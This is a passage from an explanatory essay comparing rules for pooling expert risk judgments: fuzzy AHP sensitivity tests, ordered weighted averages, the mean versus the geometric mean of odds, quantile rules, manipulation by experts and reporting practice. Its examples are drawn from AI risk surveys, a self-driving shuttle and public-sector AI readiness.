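The minimum–mean–maximum rule puts X first because the upper limit of 9 is further from the middle value than the lower limit of 1. A single expert sets that upper limit, and adding more experts would not lower it. If nine experts rated X at (1, 2, 3) and one rated it at (7, 8, 9), the component-wise mean would have a centre of 2.6, but the minimum–mean–maximum rule would still give 4.2. The rule may suit an analyst who wants the merged range to cover every opinion, but it is a poor way to find a typical opinion, and the final conversion to one number mixes these two purposes.

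Ordered weighted averages make the treatment of extremes explicit. Ronald Yager introduced them in 1988. If $b_1$ is the highest rating, $b_2$ the next highest and so on, the result is

$$w_1b_1 + w_2b_2 + \dots + w_nb_n$$

Equal weights give the mean, all the weight on $b_1$ gives the maximum, and all the weight on the middle position gives the median. The centres of the ratings for X are 8, 2 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give X a score of 5.0, above Y's 4.5. Reversing the weights gives X 3.2. X ranks higher whenever the top position has more than about 42% of the weight. A cautious regulator could choose such weights on purpose, and readers could see from them how cautious the ranking is.

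### Tests of fuzzy AHP

*Comparative Sensitivity Analysis of Some Fuzzy AHP Methods* (Vinogradova-Zinkevič, 2023) tested how stable such results are. The first test used 11 tables of comparisons, each covering four to seven criteria. A program randomly raised or lowered the whole-number comparisons by 1, discarded inconsistent tables and recalculated the weights, with 10,000 attempts per table. Depending on the fuzzy method, criteria kept their exact rank in 64% to 73% of cases on average, and the top criterion stayed on top in 81% to 85%.

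One popular method, extent analysis, often gave criteria no weight at all. It weights a criterion by how plausible it is that the criterion matters more than each of the others. If its range lies entirely below the range of another criterion, its weight is zero, even if the experts considered it fairly important. The number of zeros depended heavily on how wide a range the analyst attached to each verbal answer:

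| Meaning of the verbal answers | Criteria with zero weight, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Most answers span one point either way, such as (4, 5, 6) | 29 |
| The same, but with wider ranges for "equal" and "extreme" | 16 |
| Most answers span two points either way, such as (3, 5, 7) | 4 |

The experts' words were the same in all three rows. Ibrahim and colleagues also used extent analysis, which gave performance a weight of zero even though one of their four judges had rated performance 5 times as important as security.

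Vinogradova-Zinkevič tested rules for merging the judgments of seven experts who had compared six criteria. When the minimum–mean–maximum rule converted the experts' ordinary answers into fuzzy numbers, most methods kept the criteria in the same ranks about 99% of the time. A rule that used the mean plus and minus one standard deviation was less stable and could produce values near zero that distorted the weights.

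The last test compared ways to merge answers that were already fuzzy. The Lambda-Max method, which calculates weights from each expert's lower, middle and upper values and then combines the experts with a geometric mean, gave the most stable ranking. It kept 99.7% of ranks in place, compared with 99.3% for minimum–mean–maximum merging. The component-wise arithmetic mean was best at keeping the top criterion first, at 100%. Under extent analysis, component-wise merging gave the two least important criteria zero weight, while minimum–mean–maximum merging gave every criterion some weight.

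The 99% figures are probably too encouraging for panels on AI risk. Vinogradova-Zinkevič selected seven experts for their close agreement, with a concordance of 0.895 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random changes to seven sets of answers partly cancel out. The results of different aggregation rules diverge most when experts disagree, as they do about X. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, since a method that gave every panel the same ranking would be perfectly stable.

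### Risks of a self-driving shuttle

*A comparative analysis of Fuzzy AHP and Fuzzy VIKOR methods* (Mehrparvar, Majak and Karjust, 2024) ranked seven sources of risk for a self-driving shuttle built at Tallinn University of Technology. Six experts compared the risks in pairs, and the researchers merged their answers with the minimum–mean–maximum rule. They then applied fuzzy AHP and fuzzy VIKOR, a method that balances an option's total shortfall across all criteria against its worst shortfall on any one.

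Fuzzy AHP and fuzzy VIKOR both ranked the sensors first, followed by the low-level control system, mechanical faults, cybersecurity and weather. Their rankings differed only in the last two places. Fuzzy AHP ranked the communication link sixth and the main computer with its AI software seventh, and fuzzy VIKOR reversed them.

The top five therefore look solid, but we can learn little about AHP and VIKOR from the swap. The AHP weights of the last two risks were 0.092 and 0.089, which is nearly a tie. An earlier fuzzy AHP study of the same shuttle ranked the computer sixth and the link seventh, as VIKOR did, so two versions of AHP also disagreed with each other. On the middle values alone, the computer would have ranked fifth, with 1.03 against 0.99 for both the link and the weather. The link overtook it because its upper limit was much higher, 3.86 against 2.64. It would be more useful for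 a safety engineer to know why some expert rated the link so highly than which of the two came last.

### Testing an AI readiness ranking

Researchers who publish a multi-criteria ranking often don't check whether another method would change it. Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026), in *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration*, observe that validation has typically meant comparing efficiency, checking consistency or illustrating a method with real cases. They went further in validating their own framework, which rates how ready public offices are to adopt AI.

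One study used the geometric mean to combine comparisons from 59 experts, then used the eigenvector to weight 13 criteria, such as data, leadership and skills. It ranked eight organisations, three real and five invented, by five methods: a weighted sum, a weighted product, a blend of the two, TOPSIS, and a set of rules that sorts organisations into classes. Each organisation was rated "No", "Maybe" or "Yes" on every criterion, normally scored as 0, 0.5 and 1.

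The rankings had a concordance of 0.97, and the three real organisations kept the same order under every method. The changes occurred in third to fifth place:

| | Weighted sum | Weighted product | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second real organisation | 0.542 (3rd) | 0.330 (4th) | 0.518 (3rd) |
| Invented: "Maybe" on everything | 0.500 (5th) | 0.505 (3rd) | 0.500 (5th) |
| Invented: mixed answers | 0.519 (4th) | 0.217 (5th) | 0.503 (4th) |

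The real organisation has a "No" for data, ease of use and resources, which sharply lowers its score under the weighted product. Whether it should rank above an organisation that is half ready in every respect depends on whether its strengths can make up for missing data. A city that wants to train its own AI system probably can't do without data, while one that buys a finished product may be able to.

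Pevcin and colleagues replaced zeros with 0.01 when computing the product, which was arbitrary but harmless here. The published scores imply that a floor of 0.1 would raise the real organisation's score from 0.33 to about 0.49, still below the 0.55 that the all-"Maybe" profile would then get.

The concordance of 0.97 overstates how much the methods agree on hard cases. One invented organisation had "Yes" on everything and another had "No" on everything, so any sensible method ranks them first and last. For the three organisations in the table, the same measure is about 0.3. A low figure is expected because these are the ones whose ranks changed, but a robustness test is most useful for close cases like these.

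All five methods also used the same weights, so comparing them doesn't test whether the ranking depends on the weights. Pevcin and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also report checking consistency on the merged comparisons, which can be consistent even when individual experts contradict themselves.

### Do fuzzy methods capture vagueness?

Supporters of fuzzy methods argue that "very strongly more important" has no exact numerical meaning, so a range such as (6, 7, 8) records the judgment more accurately than a single 7. Experts can also give a wider range when they are hesitant and a narrower one when they are confident, which an ordinary rating doesn't allow.

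In practice, the analyst often sets the ranges. An expert picks a phrase, and a conversion table assigns the same range to everyone who picks it, so the range doesn't show how sure each expert was. Vinogradova-Zinkevič counts about 80 fuzzy scales in published research. Combining just four of them with four merging rules and six ways of calculating weights gives 96 versions of the same analysis. If a researcher reports only one, readers can't tell what the others would have shown.

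Fuzzy ranges are also hard to check for accuracy. Test questions can show whether an expert's 80% ranges are well calibrated, but they can't do this for fuzzy ratings, because a degree of fit is not a probability. Most of these methods turn the ranges back into single numbers for the final ranking, which discards the uncertainty the ranges were supposed to preserve.

The extra work may also change very little. In the Vilnius tests, weights from the fuzzy geometric mean correlated at 0.998 or higher with those from ordinary AHP on the four nine-level scales. Other fuzzy methods differed more, with correlations down to about 0.91, but the tests had no correct answer to show that the differences were improvements. Vinogradova-Zinkevič also reports that Triantaphyllou and Lin compared five fuzzy methods in 500 random trials and found none fully reliable. Contradictions became more common as the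 number of options grew.

Fuzzy ratings are easiest to defend when the experts choose their own limits and the report publishes the merged ranges. For X, readers can see from a range of 1 to 9 around a middle value of 4 that the panel is deeply divided, which they could not see from 4.0 or 4.67 alone. Running ordinary AHP on the middle values alongside the fuzzy version takes almost no extra work. If the two rankings differ, as they would for the shuttle's computer and communication link, the analyst can trace the difference to particular ranges and ask the experts who gave those ranges what they meant.

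## Choosing a rule for the question and the decision

A survey organiser, a regulator and a grant-maker can need different aggregation rules for the same set of answers. This table lists a suggested rule for each of six common uses.

| Use | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describing expert opinion | Median, with the range of the middle half | Half the panel is on each side, and one wild answer barely moves it |
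| Estimating the probability of one event | Mean if experts hold rival models; geometric mean of odds if they make random errors about shared evidence | The best estimate depends on why they disagree |
| Estimating expected harm | Mean of each expert's probability times loss | Expected harm is itself an average |
| Checking a legal or safety limit | Best probability estimate, or a quantile that the limit names | Any extra caution is visible |
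| Ranking risks for funding | Mean reduction in expected harm per dollar | A large risk may be hard to reduce |
| Certifying that no area falls below a minimum | Median rating in each area, then a floor for every area | Strong areas can't offset a weak one |

Ranking risks by size is most likely to mislead when the ranking is used to allocate funding. In the 272-expert study, three risks are nearly tied at a 17% probability of catastrophe, but mitigations would reduce that probability by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, 8 for misaligned AI and 5 for environmental harm. If the three sets of mitigations cost the same, a funder who wants to prevent catastrophes would start with competitive dynamics. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates are for mitigation in general and a funder needs to know what one more grant would achieve.

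### The expected-value argument for the mean

Suppose a sure option is worth 10, and a gamble is worth 500 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. One expert puts $p$ at 10% and another at 0.1%.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | about 25 | Gamble |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 1% | about 5 | Sure option |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the gamble is equally likely to be worth 50 or 0.5, so its expected value is 25.25. The arithmetic mean gives the same answer because the gamble's value is proportional to $p$. The same calculation applies to a safeguard that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 500.

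The geometric mean of odds does worse as the low answer gets lower. If the sceptic says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled probability drops to about one in 95,000. A prize of 500,000 would then be worth only about 5, although one of the two experts still puts the chance of winning it at 10%.

The usual reply is that one extreme expert can dominate the mean. The gamble beats the sure option when the pooled probability is above 2%, so with two experts, one answer above 4% is enough to favor the gamble, whatever the other expert says. Higher stakes make this worse. With a prize of 500,000 and a panel of 100, one expert who says 0.3% is enough to favor the gamble even if the other 99 say zero. Arguments about human extinction involve similarly high stakes.

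This reply is an objection to equal weights. If the expert who says 10% is probably confused, that expert should get less weight, but the calculation should still average the gamble's value over the experts. In the original example, the gamble is the better choice if the 10% expert has more than about a 19% chance of being the one who is right. It is more useful to debate that chance than to debate which mean to use.

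Averaging probabilities gives the wrong answer when the value at stake isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose the two experts are estimating the yearly chance that an institution will fail. At 10% a year it would last 10 years on average, and at 0.1% it would last 1,000, so the expected lifetime is 505 years. The mean probability of 5.05% implies only about 20 years. It ignores the fact that every year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. In general, if $f(p)$ is the value at stake when the probability is $p$, the single probability that gives the right expected value is

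$$p^* = f^{-1}\left(\frac{f(p_1) + \dots + f(p_n)}{n}\right)$$

For the gamble, $f(p) = 500p$ and $p^*$ is the arithmetic mean. For the lifetime, $f(p) = 1/p$ and $p^*$ is the harmonic mean, about 0.2%.

If experts disagree about the size of a loss as well as its probability, the result depends on whether we multiply or average first, as it does for the steps in a chain. Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% probability and expects it to kill 1,000 people, while another gives it a 1% probability and expects it to kill a million. Their expected deaths are 100 and 10,000, which average 5,050, but multiplying the mean probability by the mean number of deaths gives about 27,500.

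### Limits and floors

A limit on risk turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision. Tammet and colleagues give the example of an AI system's answer that may be faulty. Sending it to a human reviewer is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. If a review costs $10 and releasing a faulty answer costs $500, the threshold is 2%.

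In this setting, the correct probability leads to the lowest expected loss at every threshold. High stakes are therefore no reason to switch to a pooling rule that gives a higher risk estimate, because they have already lowered the threshold and switching would count them twice.

Stakes do affect how much weight to put on forecasting records. The Brier score weights every decision threshold from 0% to 100% equally, so thresholds below 1% account for a hundredth of the comparison. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. A regulator who acts at 1% should therefore care more about how a rule performed on the logarithmic score than on the Brier score.

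Some limits are designed to use a cautious estimate. A quantile rule can provide one by ranking the answers from lowest to highest and taking the one at a fixed position. For the five answers on risk A (0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%), the 75% quantile is the fourth, 10%. Dietrich and List point out that such a rule gives a value that only a minority considers too low.

Another approach is to calculate several pooled values and keep the most cautious. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, do this for cybersecurity safeguards. They ask experts what share of attacks a safeguard stops, pool the answers with and without weights for self-rated expertise, take the mean and median of each pool, and use the lowest of the four figures until they have better data. This is sensible for one safeguard, but when a model combines several, the caution builds up into a safety margin that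 nobody chose. If three independent safeguards each stop 70% of attacks, 2.7% of attacks get past all three. Using a cautious 60% for each raises that to 6.4%, more than twice as much.

A minimum standard needs a rule for combining scores across raters as well as across areas. Suppose the minimum is 50 and seven raters score a company's security at 40, 45, 48, 49, 80, 90 and 95. The mean is 64, so the company passes, although four of the seven raters scored it below the minimum. If the rule uses the median, which is 49, the company fails. The median also works for letter grades, which can't be averaged until someone assigns numbers to them.

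Floors produce false alarms when there are many areas. If a good company has a 5% chance of failing each of ten areas through rating errors alone, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A certifier can reduce this risk by having more raters re-rate any area that falls just short.

### A flowchart and its critics

One advocate of the geometric mean of odds has drawn up a flowchart for choosing a pooling rule. It starts with the geometric mean of odds as the default and makes these exceptions:

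- If the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, average the probabilities.
- If some answers are badly calibrated outliers, leave them out. If that isn't possible, use the median.
- If the forecasters have tended to overestimate how often events happen, correct for it.
- If their pooled forecasts have been underconfident in the past, extremize.

The flowchart's author also thinks that weighting forecasts by recency and the forecaster's record matters more than the choice of rule. For the third exception, the author first suggested the geometric mean of probabilities, which had done well on Metaculus questions, but withdrew the suggestion when that rule no longer came out ahead in a later test.

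The criticism most relevant to AI risk concerns estimates that span many orders of magnitude. A reader had fitted several probability distributions to the same data on extinction risk and pooled the results with the median. The author thought the mean was better in this case, because the main aim is to rule out a large risk under any of the distributions, and advised reporting both the mean and the median. The reader still preferred the median.

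The median and the mean can differ by orders of magnitude. If five models give probabilities of one in 10 billion, one in 100 million, one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100, the median is one in a million and the mean is about one in 500. Nearly all of the mean comes from the last model. For a decision about expected harm, the mean is the right starting point, but the analyst should then check whether that model deserves a fifth of the weight. With a weight of 1%, it would contribute only one in 10,000 to the mean.

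The same reader also questioned the first exception, since models can be more or less mutually exclusive and a person's overall judgment is a kind of model too. For example, two experts may agree on how fast AI will progress but disagree on whether anyone can control it. The author tentatively suggested checking whether the forecasters rely on different information. The objection is serious for AI catastrophe, where rival models seem to explain much of the disagreement and the flowchart's exception may apply more often than its default.

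Tammet and colleagues suggest asking first what the numbers represent, and then how the sources are related, instead of starting from a default rule. Asking in this order prevents analysts from averaging the probabilities of two different routes to a disaster, a basic mistake that the flowchart would not prevent.

### When one number misleads

Suppose five experts put a risk at 1% and another five put it at 60%. The mean is 30.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 11%, but no expert holds a view close to either. By the usual convention, the median is also 30.5%, and an eleventh expert who joined one of the camps would move it to 1% or 60%. A description of this panel should report the two camps.

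Morgan generally prefers to show the range of expert judgments without combining them, and warns that if experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. Morgan also notes that most elicitations choose experts to cover the major schools of thought, not to form a representative sample. The number of experts from each school then depends partly on who was invited, and so does a mean that weights every expert equally.

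A decision-maker who has to act at once may still need a pooled probability, but if there is time to learn more, the split between experts is valuable information. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100. At a pooled probability of 30.5%, it is worth buying. Now suppose a test could show which of two equally likely camps is right. The decision-maker would pay 20 for the safeguard if the answer is 60%, and would skip it and accept an expected loss of 1 if the answer is 1%. The average cost falls from 20 to 10.5, so the test is worth up to 9.5. If all ten experts had said 30.5% for the same reasons, there would be no camps for the test to distinguish.

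Researchers disagree about whether to combine experts' estimates before feeding them into a larger model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* combines the experts into one distribution for each uncertain quantity. Morgan says one should "definitely not" feed combined distributions into a non-linear model, in which effects are not proportional to inputs. For example, if a response team can handle 600 attacks and two experts expect 100 and 1,000, the average of 550 suggests that the team will cope, although one expert predicts that it will be overwhelmed. A linear pool of the two full distributions would keep both possibilities. With several inputs, running the model once for each expert is safer.

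Pooling is also a mistake when experts have answered different questions. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put numbers on words such as "likely", and their lowest probabilities for that word spanned four orders of magnitude. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts warned that they might have read questions differently, and they had different ideas of what counts as a policy action. They also wanted an "I don't know" box, because the form offered only "very low confidence". Without such a box, averaging the panel's answers mixes judgments with guesses.

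The remedy is to clarify the question and ask again. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question in every method it covers, from full formal elicitation to one expert's judgment. It also lets experts give bounds on a probability when they can't justify a single figure. If it is too late to ask again, the analyst can group the answers by interpretation and report each group separately.

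### Strategic answers

Some experts on AI risk work for companies that a high estimate could hurt, and others have campaigned for stricter regulation. An expert who cares about the published figure may give an answer they don't believe. How far that answer moves the figure depends on the aggregation rule.

The expert who thinks the probability of risk A is 10% could report anything from 0.01% to 99.99% while the other four answers stay the same.

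| Rule | Result if honest | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.2% | 11.2% | 31.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 26.0% |
| Median | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Under the median, this expert would like to raise the result from 5% toward 10% but can't, because an answer of 10% is already above the median. A dishonest answer could only push the result further from what the expert believes. Dietrich and List show that when the panel answers a single question, an expert can never bring the result closer to their own belief by answering dishonestly under the median or any other quantile rule.

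When the risk is small, an extreme answer can easily raise the arithmetic mean but can't lower it much. It can move the geometric mean of odds substantially in either direction, and an answer of one in a billion would cut that mean to 0.09%. Trimming only partly helps. If the expert reports 99.99%, the trimmed mean drops that answer but includes the 50% that it would otherwise have dropped.

The median no longer protects against manipulation when an analyst combines several medians into a total. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of two steps in a disaster as (40%, 40%), (80%, 60%) and (60%, 10%). The medians are 60% and 40%, and their product is 24%. The third expert, whose own total is 6%, can lower the first median to 40% and the product to 16% by answering 10% instead of 60% on the first step. Taking the median of the experts' totals would prevent this, but the published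 medians for the steps might then not multiply to the published total. Dietrich and List prove more generally that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can always give consistent results, resist manipulation, and treat all experts and all competing sets of answers equally.

Whether experts take such opportunities to exaggerate depends on how much they care about honesty and what they know about the others' answers. Delphi rounds show experts the group's answers, so a study that uses them has an extra reason to avoid the mean in the final step. Murray and colleagues use the median between rounds to limit the effect of outliers, but their final simulation draws on every expert equally, so exaggerated answers can still shift the average result.

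No rule protects against a biased choice of panel. If two people who estimate 50% join the panel on risk A, the median rises from 5% to 10%, even if everyone answers honestly.

### What to publish

Health agencies have faced the same problem when deciding whether to pay for new treatments before there is much evidence. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines, which fully agreed on only a few points, such as piloting the questions, using five to ten experts and having them explain their answers. Almost none of the choices had good experimental support.

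Bojke and colleagues nevertheless recommend a standard method, so that assessments can be compared. Each expert answers individually, and the analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers and combines the distributions in an equal-weight linear pool. Analysts can depart from this method if they justify the change and test how much it affects the result. They should document every methodological choice and adjust answers only to make them more coherent, never just to reduce disagreement.

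AI risk researchers could adopt the same system with a different default for each use. The main benefit would come from fixing the rule before seeing the answers, because an analyst who has already seen a mean of 13.2% and a geometric mean of odds of 3.5% could pick whichever supports a preferred conclusion. The rule also has to be stated exactly, since "the median" can mean the median of each part or of the whole, and Epstein found that these usually gave different rulings.

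Applying a second aggregation rule is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the first. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tested whether AI forecasters are more accurate about the direction of a change when more of them agree. With the mean forecast, accuracy was 53% when at least six agreed and 44% when fewer did. With a majority vote, this advantage disappeared. The two rules always gave the same prediction when agreement was high, so agreement seemed useful only because the mean did badly when the forecasters were divided.

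Publishing the individual answers, without names, lets readers apply any rule. This matters most for surveys, which people reuse for decisions the organisers didn't anticipate. *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis* compares such reuse to a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Readers who have only the median can't recover the mean or combine the survey properly with another one.

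Studies should also publish the experts' reasons, because even a full list of probabilities can leave out important information. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Neither has the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. The third player is therefore certain to win, but every kind of average of the two estimates gives 50%.

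For risk A, a good summary could be short: "Five experts answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. We chose the mean in advance because the estimate will be used to calculate expected harm. The mean is 13.2%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.5%. Only the mean is above the 10% limit, and it would be below it if the highest answer were under 33.9%." A regulator who reads this knows to ask the fifth expert next why they said 50%.
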